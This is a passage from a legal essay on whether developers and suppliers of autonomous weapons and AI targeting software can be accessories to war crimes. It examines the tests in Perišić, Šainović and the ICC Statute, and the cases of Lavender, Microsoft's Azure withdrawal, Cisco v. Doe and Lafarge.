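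Knowing that a weapon will sometimes make errors cannot be enough for guilt. With an error rate of one percent, the chance of at least one error reaches 90 percent after 230 attacks, so almost any weapon in wide use will eventually hit the wrong target. The law of war does not forbid every attack that carries a risk to civilians. Knowledge of the error rate is more incriminating if the developer also knows how the army will respond to it. An army might use the weapon only against warships far from civilian traffic, or it might release the same weapon in a crowded city and ignore the errors.

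Test results can be more informative than an overall rate because they may show when the weapon fails. Winter gives the example of RoboWeedMaps, an agricultural system that could fail to recognise a weed if a beetle had eaten part of a leaf. He argues that engineers working on military image recognition would also know its weaknesses. If tests show that a weapon cannot recognise soldiers who are surrendering, its developers know of a specific danger. But they may still expect the army to keep it away from places where soldiers are likely to surrender.

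Many states must review the legality of new weapons, and the SIPRI report explains that these reviews can lead to instructions on lawful use in the weapon's manual. If a commander ignores those instructions, that is evidence of his intent or knowledge. The manual can also be a defence for the developer, because it shows that he warned the army and had reason to expect it to follow the advice. That defence weakens if he learns that commanders routinely ignore the manual and he continues to help them.

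Incident reports are usually the best evidence of such knowledge, because they describe what happened in real attacks. Suppose Coco's general and the developer both receive reports that the weapon has killed civilians in three markets. The general orders more attacks on markets without changing anything, and the developer, knowing this, supplies more weapons. The reports show what both knew about the weapon, and the developer can tell from the new orders how the general intends to use it. A single report of an unexplained malfunction, which the army promises to investigate, would prove much less.

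Some failures will be impossible to predict, particularly if the weapon keeps learning after deployment. The SIPRI report says nobody can be criminally responsible for behaviour they could not foresee, since intent and knowledge both depend on foresight. A developer who could have discovered a fault but never ran the tests may have been negligent, but negligence is not enough for aiding and abetting or, generally, for war crimes. The knowledge test can therefore protect a careless developer better than a careful one who finds the fault and supplies the weapon anyway.

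### Three ways to reach the developer

Scharf and Bazzy want courts to adapt the existing law without waiting for a new treaty. They focus mainly on decision-support systems, which recommend targets but leave the decision to people. They propose treating such a system as a "digital co-perpetrator" that is never itself charged, so that commanders, programmers and procurement officers can be its accessories. They say this would not require courts to recognise AI as a legal person.

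Even if a court calls the system a perpetrator, it still has to find that someone had the mental state for the crime. If the analyst who approved the strike had it, the analyst is the principal and the court does not need a digital perpetrator. If nobody had it, Coco's objection still applies.

Scharf and Bazzy also argue that accessory liability should reach people who "knew or should have known" that they were enabling a system that bypassed legal safeguards. They cite a 2003 book for this standard and present the ICC's 2014 *Katanga* judgment as a starting point for their approach. But Katanga's conviction rested on what he actually knew of the militia's intentions, and Article 25(3)(d) does not cover a person who only should have known.

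Article 28 of the ICC Statute uses a "should have known" standard in making military commanders responsible for failing to control their forces. Scharf and Bazzy would also extend command responsibility, by treating AI systems as "digital subordinates" and some developers as commanders. Coco objects that a weapon is not a subordinate and cannot commit the crime that the doctrine requires. A developer at a private company would also rarely have a commander's control over troops.

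Their standard would at least remove the advantage of remaining ignorant of a weapon's faults, but it would do so by punishing negligence. That is hard to reconcile with their criticism of Winter's preferred theory, the extended form of joint criminal enterprise. They call its foreseeability requirement a negligence standard and side with courts that have resisted weakening the mental element.

Winter thinks this theory, which the ICTY used to convict Tadić, could reach military programmers and some employees of defence contractors, but few developers of general commercial software. For example, a programmer who joined a plan to drive an ethnic group from its land with autonomous weapons could be responsible for foreseeable killings outside the plan if he knew they might happen.

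That example works because the plan is already criminal. Winter accepts that a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough, but he also says military developers' common purpose will probably be to prepare to fight enemy forces. Preparing to fight is not a crime, so most of the developers he has in mind would not meet his first condition. He also concedes that the prosecution must prove another person's crime, so the missing-principal problem remains.

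Winter defends the lower mental threshold by arguing that aiding and abetting is the more serious form of liability. Stanišić and Simatović received longer sentences once appeal judges treated them as members of a joint criminal enterprise, which suggests otherwise, although those sentences also covered crimes in more places. Another weakness of joint criminal enterprise is that the ICC does not apply its extended form, and the UN-backed court for Khmer Rouge crimes in Cambodia held that this form was not part of customary law in the 1970s.

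In *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* (2024), Marta Bo asks whether programmers can be liable as principals, which would not require another person to have committed a crime. She sets accessory liability aside and focuses on causation. Programmers decide how a weapon identifies objects and responds to its surroundings, and she argues that their control continues when those decisions take effect in battle. They may also update the software during the war, which would make the link to the conflict easier to prove.

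Bo limits this responsibility to risks that programmers could foresee and that fell within their own duties. Programmers might be responsible for a faulty method of recognising targets, but not for a jammed signal or an unforeseeable enemy tactic. Their responsibility for a hacked weapon would depend on whether the attack was foreseeable and whether the weapon could have been protected against it.

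This is the most promising of the three proposals when the soldier is innocent, because the developer's guilt no longer depends on the soldier's. But it solves only the problem of conduct. Bo accepts that negligent programming is not a war crime and that it is disputed whether recklessness is enough under the ICC Statute. If it is not, she acknowledges, programmers would escape responsibility in most of the likely cases. Her theory would then reach mainly programmers who intended an unlawful attack or knew that one would follow, at least at the ICC, and Coco already regards a person who deliberately corrupts a targeting system to kill civilians as a possible principal.

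### Compensation without a conviction

In *War Torts* (2016), Rebecca Crootof doubts that criminal law is the right response to every unlawful death caused by an autonomous weapon. She imagines an autonomous armed vessel on patrol that mistakes a cruise ship for an enemy warship and sinks it. If nobody acted intentionally or recklessly, she argues, nobody is criminally liable. She would make the state responsible for the harm and require it to compensate the victims.

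Crootof's model is tort law, which lets people claim compensation for wrongful injuries. Courts developed it during the Industrial Revolution, when useful machines began injuring large numbers of strangers. She believes autonomous weapons are similarly valuable and dangerous, and may sometimes be more humane than soldiers. Criminal law is suited to prohibiting conduct such as massacres, while tort law can allow a risky activity and make whoever carries it out pay for the damage.

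This has a clear advantage over stretching accessory liability, because the passengers' families could receive compensation without proving what any programmer knew, and judges would not have to invent a guilty mind to justify it. Crootof intends the scheme to complement criminal law, so a developer who knowingly helped a commander murder civilians could still face prosecution.

Getting states to agree to it would be difficult. Crootof herself notes that governments have shown little interest in effective international tort law, and that most treaties on compensation for cross-border environmental damage have never come into force. The ICC can order reparations only against a person it has convicted, which would not help the families if nobody had committed a crime. A claim against the state might not affect the company that built the vessel, unless the state could recover the money from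 the company or stopped buying its weapons.

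## When would supplying dual-use AI make someone an accessory?

When a commander uses a decision-support system to plan a deliberate attack on civilians, the commander is a human principal, and whoever supplied the software may be an accessory. The supplier's guilt depends on what the software contributed, what the supplier knew and, under some tests, what the supplier was trying to achieve.

### Lavender and Gospel

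The best-known systems of this kind are Israel's Lavender and Gospel. According to press reports based largely on interviews with unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, the army used Lavender in Gaza to mark people as suspected militants, and Gospel to recommend buildings to strike. Scharf and Bazzy repeat the most serious allegations about Lavender, which are that early in the war officers could accept its lists with minimal scrutiny of the underlying intelligence, and that analysts often spent only twenty seconds on a target, mainly checking that the person was male.

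The Israeli army replied in 2024 that it does not use AI to identify terrorists or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and denied that the database was a list of people approved for attack. It said analysts must independently check that each target meets the requirements of international law. It has also described Gospel as a tool that makes recommendations to human analysts.

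Even if the allegations are true, they do not show that a supplier committed a crime. A prosecutor would first have to prove that someone who approved a strike had the necessary mental state, and a hurried check may show only carelessness. The allegations also do not identify an outside supplier who knew of a particular crime and helped with it. Scharf and Bazzy report that army units, such as the intelligence Unit 8200, lead the development of the army's AI, in collaboration with universities and companies.

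### A hypothetical supplier

Suppose an executive who wants only to be paid sells an army a model that recommends targets. The army uses it lawfully against an armed group in the north of the country, but commanders in the south use it to find civilians from an ethnic minority and order attacks on them. The commanders are principals under every test, because they mean to kill civilians.

Software that finds people can have a substantial effect on such attacks. In *Doe I v. Cisco Systems, Inc* (2023), a civil case about surveillance technology, the US Court of Appeals for the Ninth Circuit cited examples from before computers did this work. A Nuremberg tribunal held Waldemar Klingelhoefer responsible as an accessory because he had located Communist officials and given lists of them to the organisation that killed them. Appeal judges at the Rwanda tribunal found that Emmanuel Rukundo, a military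 chaplain, had substantially assisted abductions and killings by pointing out Tutsi refugees to soldiers. The model would contribute much less if the southern commanders ignored its recommendations and shelled whole districts.

The table shows the likely results if the model did have a substantial effect. In the rows on renewal, support and withdrawal, the executive has read and believes credible reports of the southern attacks.

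| Fact that changes | *Perišić* | *Šainović* | ICC Article 25(3)(c) | ICC Article 25(3)(d) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He sells a standard product and knows of no crimes | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| He renews the contract after the reports | Probably not guilty | Probably guilty | Uncertain, but probably not guilty | Probably guilty |
| He has the model customised for an unlawful target list | Probably guilty | Guilty | Probably guilty | Guilty, if the commanders form a group with a common purpose |
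| His company keeps providing technical support | Not guilty for routine support, but possibly guilty for help with a particular attack | Probably guilty | Uncertain | Probably guilty |
| He withdraws the service | Probably not guilty of later attacks | Not guilty of later attacks, unless help he gave knowingly still contributes to them | Probably not guilty of later attacks | Same as *Šainović* |

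### Reports of crimes and a renewed contract

The first sale is lawful under all four tests because the executive does not know of any crime. Lack of proven knowledge also protected suppliers of far more dangerous goods in the I.G. Farben trial at Nuremberg. As the Ninth Circuit notes, the judges acquitted the defendants over sales of poison gas to German security forces because the evidence did not show that they knew of its criminal use. In the Zyklon B case, the court convicted suppliers because it was satisfied that they knew.

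If the executive reads that southern commanders are using his model to hunt civilians and renews the contract anyway, he would probably be guilty under *Šainović* of assisting attacks that follow the renewal. His guilt is less certain if he reads only that the army commits crimes, with nothing connecting the model to them.

The plaintiffs in *Cisco* tried to prove knowledge partly from public sources, citing US State Department reports, press coverage, and shareholder resolutions from seven different years between 2002 and 2010. The Ninth Circuit accepted that a court can infer knowledge when abuses are common knowledge. But it was deciding whether a civil claim could go ahead, and had to assume that the plaintiffs' allegations were true. A criminal court would need proof beyond reasonable doubt that the executive himself knew. A published report helps prove this only if he saw it and had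 reason to take it seriously.

Under *Perišić*, renewing the contract would probably not make the executive an accessory. The model has a lawful use in the north, and a court could reasonably infer that he meant to support that campaign. He probably would not meet the purpose test in Article 25(3)(c) either, since he renews in order to be paid. The looser reasoning in *Ngaïssona* might not extend to an outside seller like him.

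He faces a greater risk of liability under Article 25(3)(d). The whole army need not share a criminal purpose, because the southern commanders can be the relevant group. Coco thinks the provision may cover a technology supplier in a similar example, who provides or maintains an AI system knowing that his client intends to use it for crime. Under *Katanga*, the prosecution would also have to connect the software to the southern attacks.

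### Customisation and technical support

Now suppose that the southern commanders send the company a list of the minority's teachers and priests and ask for a version of the model that will find them. The executive approves the work. The company has now adapted its product to particular crimes, which supplies the link that the *Perišić* majority could not find. The approval is also strong evidence of purpose, because even if the executive wants only the fee, he earns it by making the search for these people succeed.

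The prosecution and defence could still dispute what the executive understood the list to be. If the army described the names as fighters and he believed it, he did not know that he was assisting a crime. Coco imagines an intelligence officer who oversees a system that flags people by ethnicity and religion. The officer recognises that the system could be misused but justifies it on grounds of national security, and the government later uses the flags to detain members of the group arbitrarily. Coco thinks the officer's guilt would depend on whether the law requires purpose. But guilt may be hard to establish even under the knowledge test, because an officer who sees that a system could be misused does not necessarily know that misuse is probable. An executive who has read a list of priests has much less reason to doubt that it is.

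The allegations against Cisco, an American technology company, concern this kind of customisation. The plaintiffs practise Falun Gong, a religious movement that the Chinese Communist Party outlawed in 1999. They say Cisco helped build the Golden Shield, a national surveillance system that let the authorities identify, detain and torture them. Justice Sotomayor set out the allegations, which no court has tried, in her dissent in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cisco Systems, Inc., et al. v. Doe et al* (2026). According to the complaint, Cisco promised to tailor the system to the campaign against Falun Gong, and engineers in the United States designed it to recognise Falun Gong members' online activity.

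The Ninth Circuit thought the allegations against Cisco would probably satisfy even a purpose test. It reasoned that Cisco had supported the campaign and profited from it, and would not have won the contracts without tailoring its product. The tailoring is stronger evidence of purpose than the profit. Profit alone proves little, since every paid supplier benefits from a sale.

The complaint also alleges that engineers in California kept supporting, upgrading and expanding the Golden Shield for years. This matters because a supplier who knew nothing at the time of the sale may know a great deal by the next update. In the hypothetical, a security patch sent to every customer would probably contribute too little to the southern attacks to make the executive guilty, while repairing the model during an attack on a village would contribute far more. Between these extremes, a court may add the contributions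 together. The Ninth Circuit, drawing on the *Taylor* appeal judgment, treats their cumulative effect as decisive, so no single repair has to be substantial.

Under *Perišić*, routine support would be general assistance with lawful uses, but repairing the model during the attack could be evidence of specific direction. The result under Article 25(3)(c) is harder to predict, because an engineer whose repair allows the attack to continue may be acting to facilitate it or may be fulfilling a service contract without caring whether it continues.

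### Microsoft's decision to withdraw services

If the executive switches off the model, he stops contributing to the crimes but remains responsible for any help that already made him an accessory. The army loses access immediately if the model runs on the company's servers, but if it has its own copy, it may use that copy in attacks for years. The executive would not be guilty of aiding those attacks if he learned of the crimes only after delivering the copy. If he knew about the crimes when he delivered it, his withdrawal may come too late under *Šainović*, although a court might find that an ageing copy no longer has a substantial effect on the crimes.

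On 6 August 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military unit was using Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, to store recordings of Palestinians' phone calls obtained through mass surveillance. In May, Microsoft (2025) had said that it had so far found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to target or harm people in Gaza. After the report, it announced a formal review by an outside law firm and said that its standard terms prohibit mass surveillance of civilians.

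On 25 September, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had found evidence supporting parts of the report, including evidence that the Israeli defence ministry used Azure storage in the Netherlands and AI services. He said Microsoft had therefore disabled specified subscriptions but would continue its cybersecurity work for Israel.

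This statement concerns a breach of contract terms. It does not show that Microsoft or its staff committed a crime, and surveillance alone does not prove a war crime. A prosecutor would have to identify a crime, such as an unlawful attack or persecution, show that the storage or AI services contributed to it, and prove that someone at Microsoft knew this at the time.

Proving knowledge could be difficult, because Smith says the reviewers examined Microsoft's own business records and never looked at the ministry's content. He acknowledged that The Guardian's sources had information that Microsoft could not obtain because of its privacy commitments. A cloud provider can therefore host the evidence of a crime without having read it. Its managers can still learn of allegations from outside warnings. Tech Justice Law's *Microsoft's Continued Provision of Products and Services* (2026) announced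 a second warning from rights groups to the company's leadership in December 2026. Such a warning does not prove the allegations, but managers who receive it cannot easily claim they were unaware of them.

Withdrawal may also do little to stop the customer. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Microsoft terminates IDF's access to technology used to operate mass surveillance system* carries The Guardian's report that the unit appeared to have moved its data out of the Netherlands within days of the first article. Intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud instead. The first supplier would not be excused because another was available, since help need not be indispensable to make someone an accessory.

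In June 2026 Microsoft announced stronger checks before signing national security contracts, according to The National's *Microsoft to strengthen human rights governance after review into Israeli military's use* (2026). It will also periodically review whether customers comply with its acceptable use policy, particularly in high-risk conflict zones, as Ynet's *Microsoft changes its human rights policy following review of IDF's use* reports. Such reviews could prevent crimes, but they would also leave a record of what managers learned before renewing each contract.

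### *Cisco v. Doe* and criminal law

The Falun Gong plaintiffs sued Cisco in 2011 under the Alien Tort Statute, a 1789 law that lets foreigners bring certain claims in American courts for violations of international law. In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit allowed the claim against the company to proceed. It held that aiding and abetting under customary international law requires knowing assistance that has a substantial effect on the crime. Cisco had relied on *Perišić* to argue for specific direction, but the judges called that decision an "outlier" that the ICTY had repudiated. They also rejected a defense based on the technology's lawful uses, because help can be substantial even if the recipient also uses it for legitimate policing.

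The judges declined to adopt the ICC's purpose test as customary law, noting that under Article 10 of the ICC Statute, the relevant part of the Statute does not limit existing or developing international law for other purposes. Two other federal appeals courts had relied on the Statute to require purpose, while a third had accepted knowledge. Cisco (2025) asked the Supreme Court to settle this disagreement and to decide whether such claims were possible at all.

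The U.S. Supreme Court reversed the Ninth Circuit on 23 June 2026 without deciding whether aiding and abetting requires knowledge or purpose. It held, by six votes to three, that courts may not create new rights to sue under the 1789 law for violations of international norms. The majority reasoned that Congress has that power and that such suits inherently affect foreign policy. Since the victims had no right to sue over the violations themselves, they could not sue over Cisco's alleged assistance either. The court also held that the Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 does not cover aiding and abetting, so one plaintiff's claim against two Cisco executives failed. Justices Kagan and Jackson, who dissented on the 1789 law, agreed with that result.

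The ruling does not change criminal law, because a prosecutor does not need a private right to sue. The justices did not say that assisting torture is lawful, and Justice Sotomayor noted that Cisco had not disputed before them that international law recognises aiding and abetting. An American ruling on civil claims also does not bind the ICC or courts in other countries. The Ninth Circuit's decision no longer has force as a judgment, but other judges can still find its account of the international cases persuasive, since the Supreme Court did not examine that account.

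### Lafarge and the French knowledge rule

French prosecutors, unlike those at the ICC, can charge companies. The cement maker Lafarge kept a plant running in northern Syria until 2014, and its Syrian subsidiary paid armed groups, including Islamic State. In 2026 a Paris court convicted Lafarge of financing terrorism. That offence does not require proof that the money contributed to a particular attack, so the conviction does not show that Lafarge was an accessory to the group's killings.

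A separate case over complicity in crimes against humanity is still pending. Appeal judges dropped that charge in 2019, but France's highest criminal court, the Cour de cassation, overturned their decision in September 2021. It held that someone is an accomplice to crimes against humanity if he knows that the principals are committing or will commit them and his help facilitates them. He need not share the plan behind the crimes, and wanting to continue a business is no defence. The appeal judges restored the charge in 2022, and the Cour de cassation upheld it in January 2024.

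This rule resembles *Šainović* more than the ICC's purpose test, and the executive who renews his contract could not defend himself by saying that he only wanted to be paid. But the Cour de cassation's case concerned payments of millions to an organisation whose aims the court described as purely criminal. The army in the hypothetical also conducts lawful operations, so a French court would have to look more closely at whether the executive knew that his model would assist the southern attacks.

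### Would the knowledge test reach ordinary commerce?

Companies often sell useful things to governments that commit crimes, and usually know something about those crimes. In 2009 a federal appeals court in New York dismissed claims against Talisman, a Canadian oil company, over abuses by the government of Sudan. The court required proof that the company acted with the purpose of assisting the abuses. It warned that if knowledge of abuses and ordinary commercial activity were enough for liability, private plaintiffs could in effect impose embargoes through the courts. The same worry applies to AI, because a company with millions of customers can be practically certain that some are criminals but cannot investigate every user of a general model.

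That kind of statistical certainty should not satisfy the knowledge test, because the company still does not know which crime it is assisting. The requirement of a substantial effect also protects some suppliers, but only to a limited extent. The *Taylor* appeal judges said that even satellite phones could assist crimes, and that what matters is the effect of the help. A cloud service on which an army runs most of its operations might meet that standard even without any special features. The largest suppliers' main protection is therefore that prosecutors must prove knowledge.

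The worry is more serious if courts weaken the knowledge requirement. The Ninth Circuit accepted awareness of a "substantial likelihood" that one's acts would assist a crime, and was willing to impute knowledge from widespread reports. If criminal courts did both, an executive could face prosecution for selling standard software to almost any government with a well-documented record of abuse.

Cisco also argued that it was entitled to rely on American export rules, which restricted the sale of police equipment such as batons and helmets to China but did not cover networking software. The Ninth Circuit replied that the absence of a restriction does not exempt a sale from other law. This is right, since regulators cannot anticipate every buyer's plans. But the court's answer gives a company little guidance before it signs a contract, and a prosecutor will judge the company's decision after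 the crimes have become known.

A purpose test would give suppliers more certainty, but it would also protect some who know they are assisting crimes. The executive could read that his model had located the victims of last month's massacre, renew the contract, and defend himself by saying he only wanted the revenue. EFF, an American digital rights group, welcomed the Ninth Circuit's 2023 ruling because it allowed a company to be liable without sharing a government's abusive purpose. In the Lafarge case, the Cour de cassation similarly reasoned that requiring accomplices to share the criminal plan would leave many of them unpunished, even though crimes against humanity depend on their combined help.

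The reply to the commerce argument is most convincing for a supplier with specific knowledge and the power to act on it. Unlike a dealer who has already delivered shells, a company that runs a model on its own servers may be able to disable it for the southern command and leave it available in the north, much as Microsoft disabled some subscriptions and kept others. If so, the knowledge test does not require the company to stop supporting the army's lawful operations. The choice is harder if the army shares one account or moves results between commands, because the company may then have to withdraw the whole service to avoid assisting the attacks.
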